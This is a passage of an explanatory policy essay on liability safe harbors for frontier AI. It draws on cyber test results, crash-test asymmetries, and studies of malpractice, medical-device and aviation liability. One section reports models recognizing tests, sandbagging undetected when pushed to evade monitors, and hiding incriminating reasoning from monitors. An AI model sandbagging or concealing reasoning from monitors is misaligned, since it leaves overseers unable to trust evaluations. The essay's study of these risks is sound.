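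The hardest test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, which contained a weakness for models to find, Zero Energy had stronger security controls and "no deliberately planted route to compromise" (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI published the results on December 1, 2026.

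| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to Forkast, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9. It released GPT-6 Astra only eight weeks later.

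The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company with an alert security team might have stopped it. But all three models had their safeguards off, and only the newer two succeeded.

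Other measurements show the same rapid change. AISI estimates the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over the three years of a certifier's designation under the original SB 813, the tasks would become about 200 times as long at the newer rate, and more than 20 times as long even at the older one.

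A test result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. AISI limited each attempt on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A customer who used more could therefore get better results from the model than AISI did in testing.

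The choice of test matters as much as its age. Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software and hardware in a suite called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-6 Astra on challenges rated Hard, and neither model solved any rated Elite. A regulator with only the Zero Energy results would have seen complete failure turn into complete success, while one with only the FrontierCyber results would have seen the success rate on Hard challenges more than double and the Elite challenges remain unsolved. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy would have been a poor reason to call it harmless, because it could already solve some Hard challenges on real systems.

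The harm from an outdated test depends on the rule that uses it. If a developer must add strong safeguards whenever its model can take over the network, an easy test leads to caution, perhaps too much. If the developer earns legal protection just by running the test and publishing the score, an easy test becomes a formality. Rules for updating the tests would help, but updates may not keep pace with the models. Even AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and the two newer models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

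### Rewarding only what the tests measure

A developer that aims at a required test resembles an employee whose pay depends on only part of the job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests could not measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

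In the simplest version of the model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The employee does some of both without a bonus, because people do not dislike all work. A bonus for the first task increases effort on it. If the two tasks compete for the employee's time and attention, the bonus also draws effort away from the second. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is

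*a* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits to the employer of slightly more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much more burdensome each becomes when the employee does more of the other. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is therefore the effort lost on the second task for every unit gained on the first. The bottom half of the formula is always positive, so the top half determines whether there should be a bonus at all. The bottom half reduces the bonus when the measurement is noisy (*σ*²) and the employee dislikes risk (*r*).

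Suppose an extra month of an engineer's time prevents $200,000 of expected harm if spent on the hazards in the required tests, and $500,000 if spent on other hazards. If each month gained on the first takes half a month from the second, the numerator of the formula is $200,000 minus $250,000, so the reward leaves the public $50,000 worse off for every month of testing it adds. With different numbers, the reward can be worth having. If work on one hazard makes work on the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and both improve. Training that makes a model harder to manipulate might have that effect, since it could protect against misuse that nobody has tested for.

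Unlike an ordinary bonus, a full safe harbor also removes the incentive that liability gave the developer to work on hazards the tests don't cover.

Developers can also pass a test without reducing even the hazard it covers. In the earlier worked example, the required tests cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 6% to 3%. Suppose $1.5 million of the $2 million pays for repairing a fault that the tests reveal. For $300,000, the developer could instead train the model on similar questions until it passes, leaving the fault in place and the chance of an accident at 6%. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will make the repair, because it lowers the expected harm from $30 million to $15 million. A developer with full protection will train the model to pass instead, saving $1.2 million.

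This also removes the benefit the safe harbor had when only one harm in ten led to payment. If the developer can pass the tests without repairing the fault, the risk stays the same and victims lose their claims.

### The crash tests that covered one side

Car safety offers a rare check on this reasoning, because engineers can take a vehicle that did well in the usual test and crash it on the other side. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, introduced its small-overlap test in 2012. A vehicle travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only a quarter of the width of its front end, as it might hit a tree or a utility pole. This bypasses the main structure at the front of a typical vehicle. IIHS always placed the barrier on the driver's side, because many vehicles carry a driver but no passenger.

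Carmakers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. IIHS then ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
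| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than into the driver's, and the door opened. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Only these two vehicles looked different on the two sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their structures also intruded substantially further on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used a stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side alone, a difference an inspector could not see.

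Some of the gap had innocent causes. The steering wheel and pedals need supports that also brace the driver's side. The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could have been normal variation between tests, and the Encore lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. But IIHS also ran an older test on the passenger's side of a CR-V and a RAV4. In that test, 40% of the vehicle's width hits the barrier, and both vehicles did well enough to earn a good rating. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that countries where people drive on the left run the older test on the other side of the car, so a company selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers didn't have the same reason to strengthen both sides for it. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the RAV4's good result in one test and poor result in the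 other suggest that carmakers had built for the tests they expected.

The study does not show that carmakers made the passenger's side worse than it had been before 2012. They had not cheated, either. David Zuby, chief research officer at IIHS, said the institute had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles sooner. The test gave drivers protection but was a poor guide to the safety of front-seat passengers, more than 1,600 of whom died in frontal crashes in 2014.

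These tests gave carmakers ratings and awards that help sell cars, but no legal protection, so an injured passenger could still sue over a defective design. The gap appeared anyway, which suggests that liability was a weak incentive to protect the untested side. A safe harbor might therefore have reduced passengers' safety less than critics would predict. It would still have prevented injured passengers from suing and given carmakers one more reason to concentrate on the driver's side.

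### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was being tested, according to *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), whose title quotes the model's output.

The problem has continued in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the technical report it published with the model in November 2026, lists among its main findings that the model "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". The two models performed similarly on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews such reports in detail, expects tests to become more misleading over time and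 so reads similar scores as a sign of "losing ground". The card's findings do not prove this, since a model can recognize a test and behave the same way regardless, but they do make a good score less reassuring.

Suppose one model in ten would behave dangerously in use, and a test catches nine in ten of those while passing every safe model. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well until it is over, the test catches only 45% of all dangerous models, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to almost 6%. The pass rate rises only from 91% to 95.5%, so a regulator would have little sign from the results that anything was wrong.

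Evaluators measure how often a model suspects it is being tested mainly by counting how often it says so in its written reasoning. Forkast reports that the research group Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model suspected tests less often or that it wrote down its suspicions less often. In research on how models reason about grading and oversight, OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in what models write as training continues.

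A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding gives no evidence that it sandbags on its own initiative. But the finding means that a low score no longer proves a lack of ability.

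A bad test result is harder to fake than a good one. When GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a simulated network, it shows that it can attack a network of that kind, whatever it suspected about the exercise. A failure to take over the network, or good behavior throughout a test, has more possible explanations. Safe harbors generally reward these reassuring results, even though they are weaker evidence.

Developers have tried to make their tests more like ordinary use, which should make them harder to recognize as tests. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags depends on monitors noticing the misbehavior, however, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop in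 flags could therefore reflect misbehavior that the monitors missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in a clarification added six days after release, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

There is still little direct evidence on how well tests of dangerous abilities predict what happens in use. Britain's technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used frontier models to search the government's public code for security flaws. Their report, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), warns that tests in artificial settings give only a limited understanding of real-world use. A model with a high score may be bad at finding real flaws, so tests can overstate a danger as well as miss it. Scores also depend on the evaluator's judgment. The research group METR (2026) measured how long a software task GPT-5.6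 Sol could complete and reported that the result depended heavily on its own evaluators' choices.

### When a known test is better than a jury

Defenders of safe harbors can accept this and reply that courts judge care no better. A jury also relies on imperfect signs, such as what other companies did, what each side's paid experts say and which emails survived. It decides after an accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. Engineers can at least read a published test and act on it, but a developer cannot consult a jury in advance, so it may pay for tests that cost more than the harm they prevent.

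The reply is convincing where people understand the hazard well, the test closely resembles the danger, and the cheapest way to pass is to reduce the risk. Suppose a certifier tests the water utility's AI agent by feeding it thousands of combinations of false readings from every sensor in the plant, and requires that the chlorine pump never exceed a safe limit. The developer might pass by fitting a mechanical cutoff that works whatever the agent does, which would make the town safer even if the developer's only aim was to pass. The hazards of pumps and chlorine do not change from year to year, so the test would not go out of date, and a jury would be unlikely to think of a better one.

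The reply is much weaker for an agent that can write its own software and work across the internet, because nobody can list the situations the agent will meet. It is also weak against misuse, because criminals look for whatever the tests left out, and their tools improve as the models do. A fixed set of tests is therefore least reliable for misuse, the one kind of harm that Ball's plan would protect developers from paying for. Ball's certifiers could revise their standards, but by AISI's newer estimate, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become almost six times longer between yearly audits.

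Even a good test need not settle the case, because a jury can hear both that a developer passed and what the developer knew about the test's gaps. Excluding evidence of what the developer knew makes sense only if it would mislead juries more often than it helped them. In American law, obeying a safety rule does not prove that a company was careful, but under section 288B of the Restatement, breaking one without an excuse is negligence in itself if the court has adopted the rule as its standard of care. This unequal treatment suits AI testing well, since a failed test usually reveals more than a passed one.

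## What happened when other fields limited liability

According to the ceiling argument, people who no longer have to pay for harm will take less care to prevent it. Nobody can yet test this prediction on frontier AI developers, because no state has given them a safe harbor from injury claims. But courts and legislatures have changed the liability of doctors, medical device makers and aircraft manufacturers, and economists have measured some of the results.

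Most of the studies compare two groups over time. Suppose a state limits doctors' liability and hospital deaths there fall by 6%, while deaths fall by 10% over the same years in states that kept their old law. A researcher would conclude that the limit made deaths about 4% higher than they would otherwise have been. That conclusion is right only if deaths would have fallen at the same rate in both groups without the new law.

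### Doctors held to a national standard

American malpractice law generally measures a doctor against what other doctors do, so the profession largely sets its own standard. Many states once looked only at doctors in the same area, but between 1980 and 1999, 13 states and the District of Columbia switched to a national standard. The switch raised the legal minimum where local doctors had been doing worse than the national norm and lowered it where they had been doing better. If the legal minimum acts as a ceiling, doctors in the places where it fell should have let their work slip.

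Michael Frakes, a legal scholar and economist, first studied how often doctors used various treatments and tests. In a 2013 article in the *American Economic Review*, he estimated that the gap between a state's rates and the national rates shrank by 30% to 50% after the state switched to a national standard of care. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and colleagues, 2015) found that counties' surgery rates also moved toward the national rate, especially in rural counties. Doctors evidently respond to the content of a legal standard. But these rates are weak evidence about safety, because a gap can close when some doctors do more or when others do less, and an operation may be unnecessary.

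Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, measured harm to patients separately in the two groups of states. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to compare states that switched with states that did not switch at the time. The table gives the estimated change in each kind of harm after a switch.

| Harm to patients | Where the standard rose | Where the standard fell |
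|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | −7.6% | +5.2% |
| Hospital stays that good outpatient care could prevent | −47.4% | −1.4% |
| Severe tears during childbirth | −12.6% | −4.3% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −40.3% | +11% |

Medical care improved in states where the law began to expect more of doctors. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the estimated drop in preventable hospital stays shrinks from 47.4% to 22.3% when Frakes and Jena adjust for other differences between the states and for existing trends. In states where the law began to expect less, two kinds of harm rose and two fell, and all four changes were smaller than the improvements elsewhere. Most of the rise in deaths came before the law changed, so the new standard probably did not cause it. In the published version, Frakes and Jena (2016) report no evidence that care got worse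 where standards loosened.

This is the best evidence from any field against the ceiling argument. Some of the improvement in the middle column could have happened without the switch, because states with unusually bad results tend to improve. But states with unusually good results tend to get worse, and these mostly held steady after the switch. *The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access* found the same pattern in the supply of doctors, with the share of surgical specialists rising in regions that had started below the national average and not falling in regions that had started above it.

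The main weakness is that only 14 jurisdictions switched. Each measure divides them into two groups, so a few unusual states could sway the result. An 11% rise in delivery complications is also not trivial.

Unlike a safe harbor, this reform left doctors in the good states open to lawsuits, and a jury still judged each case afterwards. The doctors also had other reasons to keep up their standards. They had trained in better methods, worked beside colleagues who used them, and often earned a fee for each additional procedure. Frakes and Jena suspect that the new standards worked partly by informing doctors of what good practice was, and doctors would still know this if the law changed again. An AI developer may likewise keep using a test that its engineers have built and trust. But nobody pays it a fee for each test, and a new model may need new tests that engineers are not yet in the habit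 of running.

### When patients could collect less

Many states have also capped the money a patient can receive for pain and suffering, as opposed to medical bills or lost wages. California set its cap at $250,000 and Wisconsin at $750,000. A cap reduces what insurers pay when a doctor is careless, but it does not change what counts as careless, and doctors do not have to do anything to benefit from it.

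Frakes and Jena found that caps on damages had no significant effect on any measure of care. Deaths in hospital rose by an estimated 0.8%, but the data are consistent with anything from a 5% fall to a 7% rise. Cancer screening rates also barely changed. A supporter of safe harbors could reasonably conclude that lawsuits did little to keep patients safe.

Most caps, however, removed only part of a typical award. David Hyman and colleagues had simulated how much each state's cap would cut an average jury verdict. Frakes and Jena also used those figures, adjusted for inflation, to project the effect of cutting verdicts by 100%. The central estimates remained at or below zero, but they were very uncertain and were consistent with a 17% rise in deaths or a 33% rise in severe childbirth injuries. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a partial cut did little harm, but only weak evidence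 about full immunity.

Other studies of caps found more harm. Frakes and Jena cite work by Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod in which preventable complications of childbirth rose after states adopted caps. They also cite an early study by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black in which harm to hospital patients rose after Texas capped awards in 2003, but they advise caution about this result because it comes from a single state. Zabinski and Black's later work, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, again found evidence that caps affected patient safety, in certain non-fatal injuries.

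Frakes and Jena attribute the weak effect of caps to the fact that malpractice law requires doctors to do only what most doctors already do. Reducing the penalty for falling below that level changes little if hardly anyone wants to fall below it. Following common practice protects an AI developer less under ordinary negligence law, because a court can find a whole industry careless, as in the tugboat case. The results on caps therefore probably understate how much liability could matter for AI.

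### Guidelines and past claims in Oregon

Neither reform gave doctors a safe harbor in exchange for meeting a written standard. Maine tried this in the 1990s, letting doctors in four specialties cite guidelines in their defense. Maine's scheme and a few similar ones in other states had no apparent effect on claims or costs, and the states let them lapse. A likely reason is that the guidelines covered few of the decisions that patients sued over.

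*Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia et al., 2014) estimated what a safe harbor rule would have changed in Oregon. Physicians reviewed 266 malpractice claims that insurers had closed between 2002 and 2009. For each claim, they judged whether a guideline applied, whether the doctor had followed it, and whether following it would have prevented the injury. Oregon never had such a law, so the study compared what happened with the reviewers' judgment of what would have happened under one.

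The reviewers could apply a guideline in only about half of the claims, according to a commentary on the medical site KevinMD (2015). The safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in three claims, or 1% of the total. An earlier KevinMD summary (2014) reports that the safe harbor would have turned 14 claims against the doctor, because the guideline would have shown that the care was substandard. If the doctors had followed the guidelines, 41 injuries, about 15% of the total, would not have occurred. Where doctors had departed from a guideline, reviewers thought 63.1% of the injuries were avoidable, according to Becker's ASC's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability*.

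The study's title emphasizes the 41 injuries, which are a measure of how much good the guidelines could do if every doctor followed them. The study did not observe any doctor changing behavior, and its other results give reason to doubt that many would. A rule that rescues a doctor in one claim out of a hundred gives doctors little reason to learn a set of guidelines. The threat of losing 14 more claims is a stronger motive, but it exists only if patients can use the guidelines as well, which Maine did not allow. A safe harbor meant to raise the standard of care mainly through the claims that doctors would lose must let plaintiffs cite the same standard.

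The Oregon study also left out doctors who did better than the guidelines and whose patients came to no harm, because every case in it began with an injury and a claim. A safe harbor might have led some of those doctors to do less. Their omission matters more for AI than for medicine. The study supports the defenders' claim that a written minimum could help the worst performers, but it does not test whether the best performers would get worse.

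### Medical devices after *Riegel*

Medical devices are a much closer parallel to AI, because the law protects companies that make a product, and the protection depends on tests. The riskiest new devices, such as heart valves, need premarket approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which examines evidence that each device is safe and effective. Most other devices take a quicker route called 510(k), in which the maker only has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

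In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that FDA premarket approval bars many state claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that these include claims of strict liability and of negligence in a device's design, testing, manufacture or labeling, to the extent that they would impose requirements different from, or in addition to, the FDA's. A patient can still sue a maker for breaking the FDA's rules. Devices that took the 510(k) route did not get this protection, so they are a natural comparison group.

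In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Plaintiffs had looked for ways around the ruling, such as arguing that a device was badly made instead of badly designed, so Galasso and Luo first checked whether the ruling had worked as lawyers expected. After 2008, major litigation over fully approved devices fell significantly relative to litigation over the 510(k) devices that had drawn the most reports of problems.

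No published study seems to have tested whether those devices then became more dangerous. Galasso and Luo come closest, but they study whether companies make safer devices after being sued, and do not compare safety before and after *Riegel*.

They measured safety by reports to the FDA of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Devices introduced during the litigation drew fewer reports overall, fewer reports of injury or death, and a smaller proportion of serious reports than devices introduced before it. Devices introduced after the litigation ended did better still. An analysis of patents, which does not depend on these reports, also suggested more work on safety.

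The main weakness is that nobody knows how often doctors used each device. If a lawsuit frightened half of them away from a company's implants, the number of injuries might halve even though each implant was as dangerous as before. The proportion of serious reports is less sensitive to usage, but it can fall without any patient being better off. If a company with 40 injuries among 100 reports starts reporting another 100 harmless malfunctions, its serious share drops from 40% to 20%. Galasso and Luo found that the totals fell as well, which makes extra reporting a less likely explanation. But doctors may also have stopped using the devices on their sickest patients, and the reports cannot show whether they did.

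*Riegel* may have made devices less safe by reducing the number of lawsuits, if lawsuits push companies toward safer devices. But that conclusion combines two separate findings. *Riegel* prevented lawsuits over devices that the FDA had examined closely, and the threat of a lawsuit may have added less to the safety of those devices than to the safety of devices on the quicker route.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) looked directly at how companies responded to the *Riegel* ruling. It compared high-risk device categories with low-risk ones, since immunity is worth more to a company when its devices are more likely to hurt patients. After the ruling, approvals rose in the high-risk categories relative to the low-risk ones. Companies evidently responded to the immunity by bringing out more of the products it covered.

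That finding could mean that companies became willing to sell devices they would once have thought too dangerous. It could also mean that fear of lawsuits had kept useful devices off the market, such as implants for people who would die without them. An economist who favors immunity for beneficial activities, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer do in some cases, would expect this rise in approvals and might welcome it. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many patients each new device helped and harmed.

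Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors treated patients differently after the ruling, in a way consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. Injured patients who cannot sue the manufacturer have more reason to sue their doctor, which gives doctors an incentive to choose devices carefully. If a safe harbor covered only AI developers, businesses that deploy AI might likewise become more cautious. SB 813 as introduced would probably have prevented this, because it seemed to protect deployers too.

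### Why accidents fell when aircraft makers were protected

The most striking result comes from aviation, where removing liability appears to have made people safer. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 generally makes manufacturers of small aircraft immune from product liability claims once an aircraft is 18 years old. A new part starts its own 18-year period. Manufacturers do not have to pass a test or obtain a certificate to qualify.

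Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to estimate how liability affects accidents. Manufacturers were no longer liable for aircraft that had turned 18, but were still liable for similar aircraft that were slightly younger. They found that the end of liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%.

Manufacturers could not have caused the drop because, as Tabarrok notes in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, they had built these aircraft decades earlier and no longer controlled them. Before the act, an owner injured in a crash, or the owner's family, might have recovered money from the manufacturer. Afterward, owners bore more of the cost of an accident themselves. They retired older aircraft, flew less at night, wore seat belts more and filed more flight plans, according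 to the summary of the study in Mother Jones (2013).

Some of the improvement came from owners flying less rather than more carefully. If owners cut their hours by 10% and had 13.6% fewer accidents, accidents per hour would have fallen by only 4%. Flying less is also a loss for people who wanted to fly, though Helland and Tabarrok describe the changes in the amount and type of flying as modest.

The study isolates the behavior of owners, so it cannot show how the act affected manufacturers' care. A law passed in 1994 could not change the design of an aircraft built in 1970. It could have affected aircraft designed later, because manufacturers knew from the start that their liability would end after 18 years. But they were still liable for those 18 years, and a manufacturer deciding how strong to make a wing would presumably care far more about claims in the first few years than about claims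 two decades away.

The act also does not block claims for people who were not aboard the aircraft, or protect a manufacturer that knowingly hid safety information from the aviation regulator. A pilot can decide not to fly an old aircraft at night, but a person whose house it hits has no part in that decision. The poisoned residents in the water utility case are like the person in the house. They did not choose the AI agent and could not have supervised it, so taking away their claim would not lead them to take any useful precautions.

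Liability may have made flying more dangerous in another way. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They argue that this raised prices and cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%, so pilots kept flying old ones. They estimate that the aging fleet increased the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly homebuilt aircraft, which crash more often. The weak part of this argument is that it attributes the whole decline in sales to liability, when fuel prices and the recession of the early 1980s also hurt sales.

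The mechanism matters for AI only if liability would keep unsafe old systems in use. That could happen in a water plant that runs the same control software for 20 years. It is a smaller worry for frontier models, which developers have been replacing every few months.

### State cybersecurity laws and the SAFETY Act

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 resembles the AI bills more than anything in medicine or aviation does. It gives a business an affirmative defense against tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must have a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its program. Utah, Connecticut and several other states later passed similar laws, although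 Connecticut's protects businesses only from punitive damages.

There seems to be no published study of how the Ohio law has affected breaches, security spending or the number of businesses that follow a framework, although eight years should have been long enough to see whether it reduced breaches. Claims that it has improved security, or encouraged businesses to stop at the minimum, are therefore supported only by argument.

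Such a study would be hard to do. Businesses do not register for the defense and may raise it only after somebody sues, so researchers cannot count the businesses that qualify. Large companies have customers in many states and would still face claims outside Ohio. A business with better monitoring could also look less secure because it discovers more breaches. The most promising approach would be to follow small businesses with mainly local customers in Ohio and in a neighboring state without such a law, and to measure both breaches and particular precautions, such as how quickly each business repairs known flaws.

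The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism products and services approved by the Department of Homeland Security. There seems to be no study of its outcomes either. Companies' willingness to apply shows that they value the protection, but not that they test more than they would without it. Attacks are also too rare for a simple count to show what effect the Act has had.

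### Which cases are most like frontier AI

How much we can learn about frontier AI from each case depends on whether the party that gains protection is also the one best able to prevent the harm, and whether the protection depended on passing tests. It also depends on whether the victims are strangers, who cannot protect themselves by bargaining or taking care. The table ranks the cases from most to least similar to frontier AI. It leaves out Oregon's safe harbor because it never existed.

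| Case | Who can prevent the harm | Are victims strangers? | Did protection depend on tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Medical devices | Mainly the maker, also the doctor | Partly | Yes, with FDA review |
| 2. SAFETY Act | The seller, its customer and the police | Mostly | Yes, with government review |
| 3. State cybersecurity laws | The business that holds the data | Often | No, on having a security program |
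| 4. Malpractice reforms | Mainly the doctor | No | No |
| 5. Small aircraft | Mainly the owner, for old aircraft | Rarely | No |

Medical devices come first because the maker creates the danger, knows the most about it and earns protection by submitting evidence to a regulator. Unlike the residents in the water case, though, a patient agrees to an operation and can ask a doctor about the risks. If device safety held up after *Riegel*, that would support immunity after a thorough official review, but it would offer little support for a safe harbor based on a developer's own documents, like the one in Illinois's SB 3444.

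The SAFETY Act and the cybersecurity laws are the better comparisons for misuse, where a criminal or terrorist does the harm and the company can only make it more difficult. The SAFETY Act ranks higher because a government department reviews each product, while a business in Ohio can assess itself and is checked only if it ends up in court. There is no outcome data for either, so neither field provides a real test of Ball's proposal to protect developers from claims over misuse.

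The malpractice studies are the most informative about behavior, and they give some reason to think that people may keep exceeding a standard after it is lowered. They give less reason to expect this of frontier AI developers, because doctors see each patient in person and belong to an old profession with settled habits, while developers are racing competitors to release products and may never meet the people those products harm.

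The aviation result is the most encouraging for those who want to limit liability, but it depends on victims who could prevent their own accidents. The nearest AI equivalent is a business that ignores the warnings on a system it has bought and is the only one harmed. Making that business bear its own losses might well lead it to supervise the system properly. The aviation study gives no reason to expect similar care from a developer whose mistakes harm other people.

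## Choosing a lenient certifier

Many safe harbor proposals let a private certifier decide whether a developer has done enough testing to earn protection. A developer that chooses and pays its certifier can look for a lenient one. Companies already choose and pay the people who check them in financial auditing, pollution control and other fields, so there is good evidence on the effects of this arrangement, including a randomized experiment.

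### Why a strict certifier can lose clients

In the earlier example, the chance of a $500 million accident was 3% after $2 million of tests and 1% after $7 million. Suppose two certifiers each charge $500,000 for a certificate that fully protects the developer from lawsuits. One requires the $7 million set of tests, and the other accepts the $2 million set.

A developer that only wants the protection saves $5 million by going to the lenient certifier. The strict certifier could not win the client back even by working for free. To stay in business, it has to accept less testing, and a new rival can then attract clients by accepting even less. This can happen without bribery, because a certifier's staff may notice that clients leave after difficult audits and start giving the next client the benefit of the doubt.

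Competition would have the opposite effect if outsiders could tell which certifier was strict, because customers would trust its certificate more and developers would pay extra for it. But test results are often confidential and take an expert to interpret. A certifier's accident record is also a poor guide when accidents are rare. Suppose each certifier in the example has ten clients that each release one such model a year. Over three years, there is a 40% chance that the lenient certifier's clients have no accidents, and a 26% chance that the strict certifier's clients have at least one.

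A full safe harbor makes the problem worse. An ordinary seal of approval is worth money only while customers trust it, but a certificate that blocks lawsuits is valuable even if everyone knows the certifier is lax.

### The objection to SB 813

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that SB 813, which would let private companies certify AI safety, could create a "race to the bottom" because certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. Under the bill, the Attorney General could refuse or revoke a certifier's designation, but the staff saw no strong oversight beyond that and doubted that the office could monitor certifiers continuously. Revocation was also the only penalty, however serious a certifier's misconduct.

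The bill required certifiers to be independent of the AI industry but set no threshold for independence. Each certifier would audit its own board, resources and funding every year and report the findings to the Attorney General. Three advocacy groups also said the bill seemed to require the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier, even if no applicant was good enough.

Fathom, the bill's sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organizations had the necessary expertise, and counted itself among them. Having few certifiers would reduce the pressure to be lenient, since a developer unhappy with one would have few others to try. It would also make revocation harder, because if an Attorney General shut down one of three certifiers, its clients would need the other two to take them on.

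Senator McNerney agreed to amendments under which the Attorney General would write conflict-of-interest rules. Certifiers would have had to report on their boards, their donors and their income from certification. These reports would have shown the Attorney General how much each certifier depended on developers' fees, but developers would still have chosen which certifier to pay.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

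The best evidence on this arrangement comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A 1996 court order required factories there with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions on three visits and reported the results to the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification, and its reports for other factories could become void. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so auditors must often have skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

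Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a two-year trial with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
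- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
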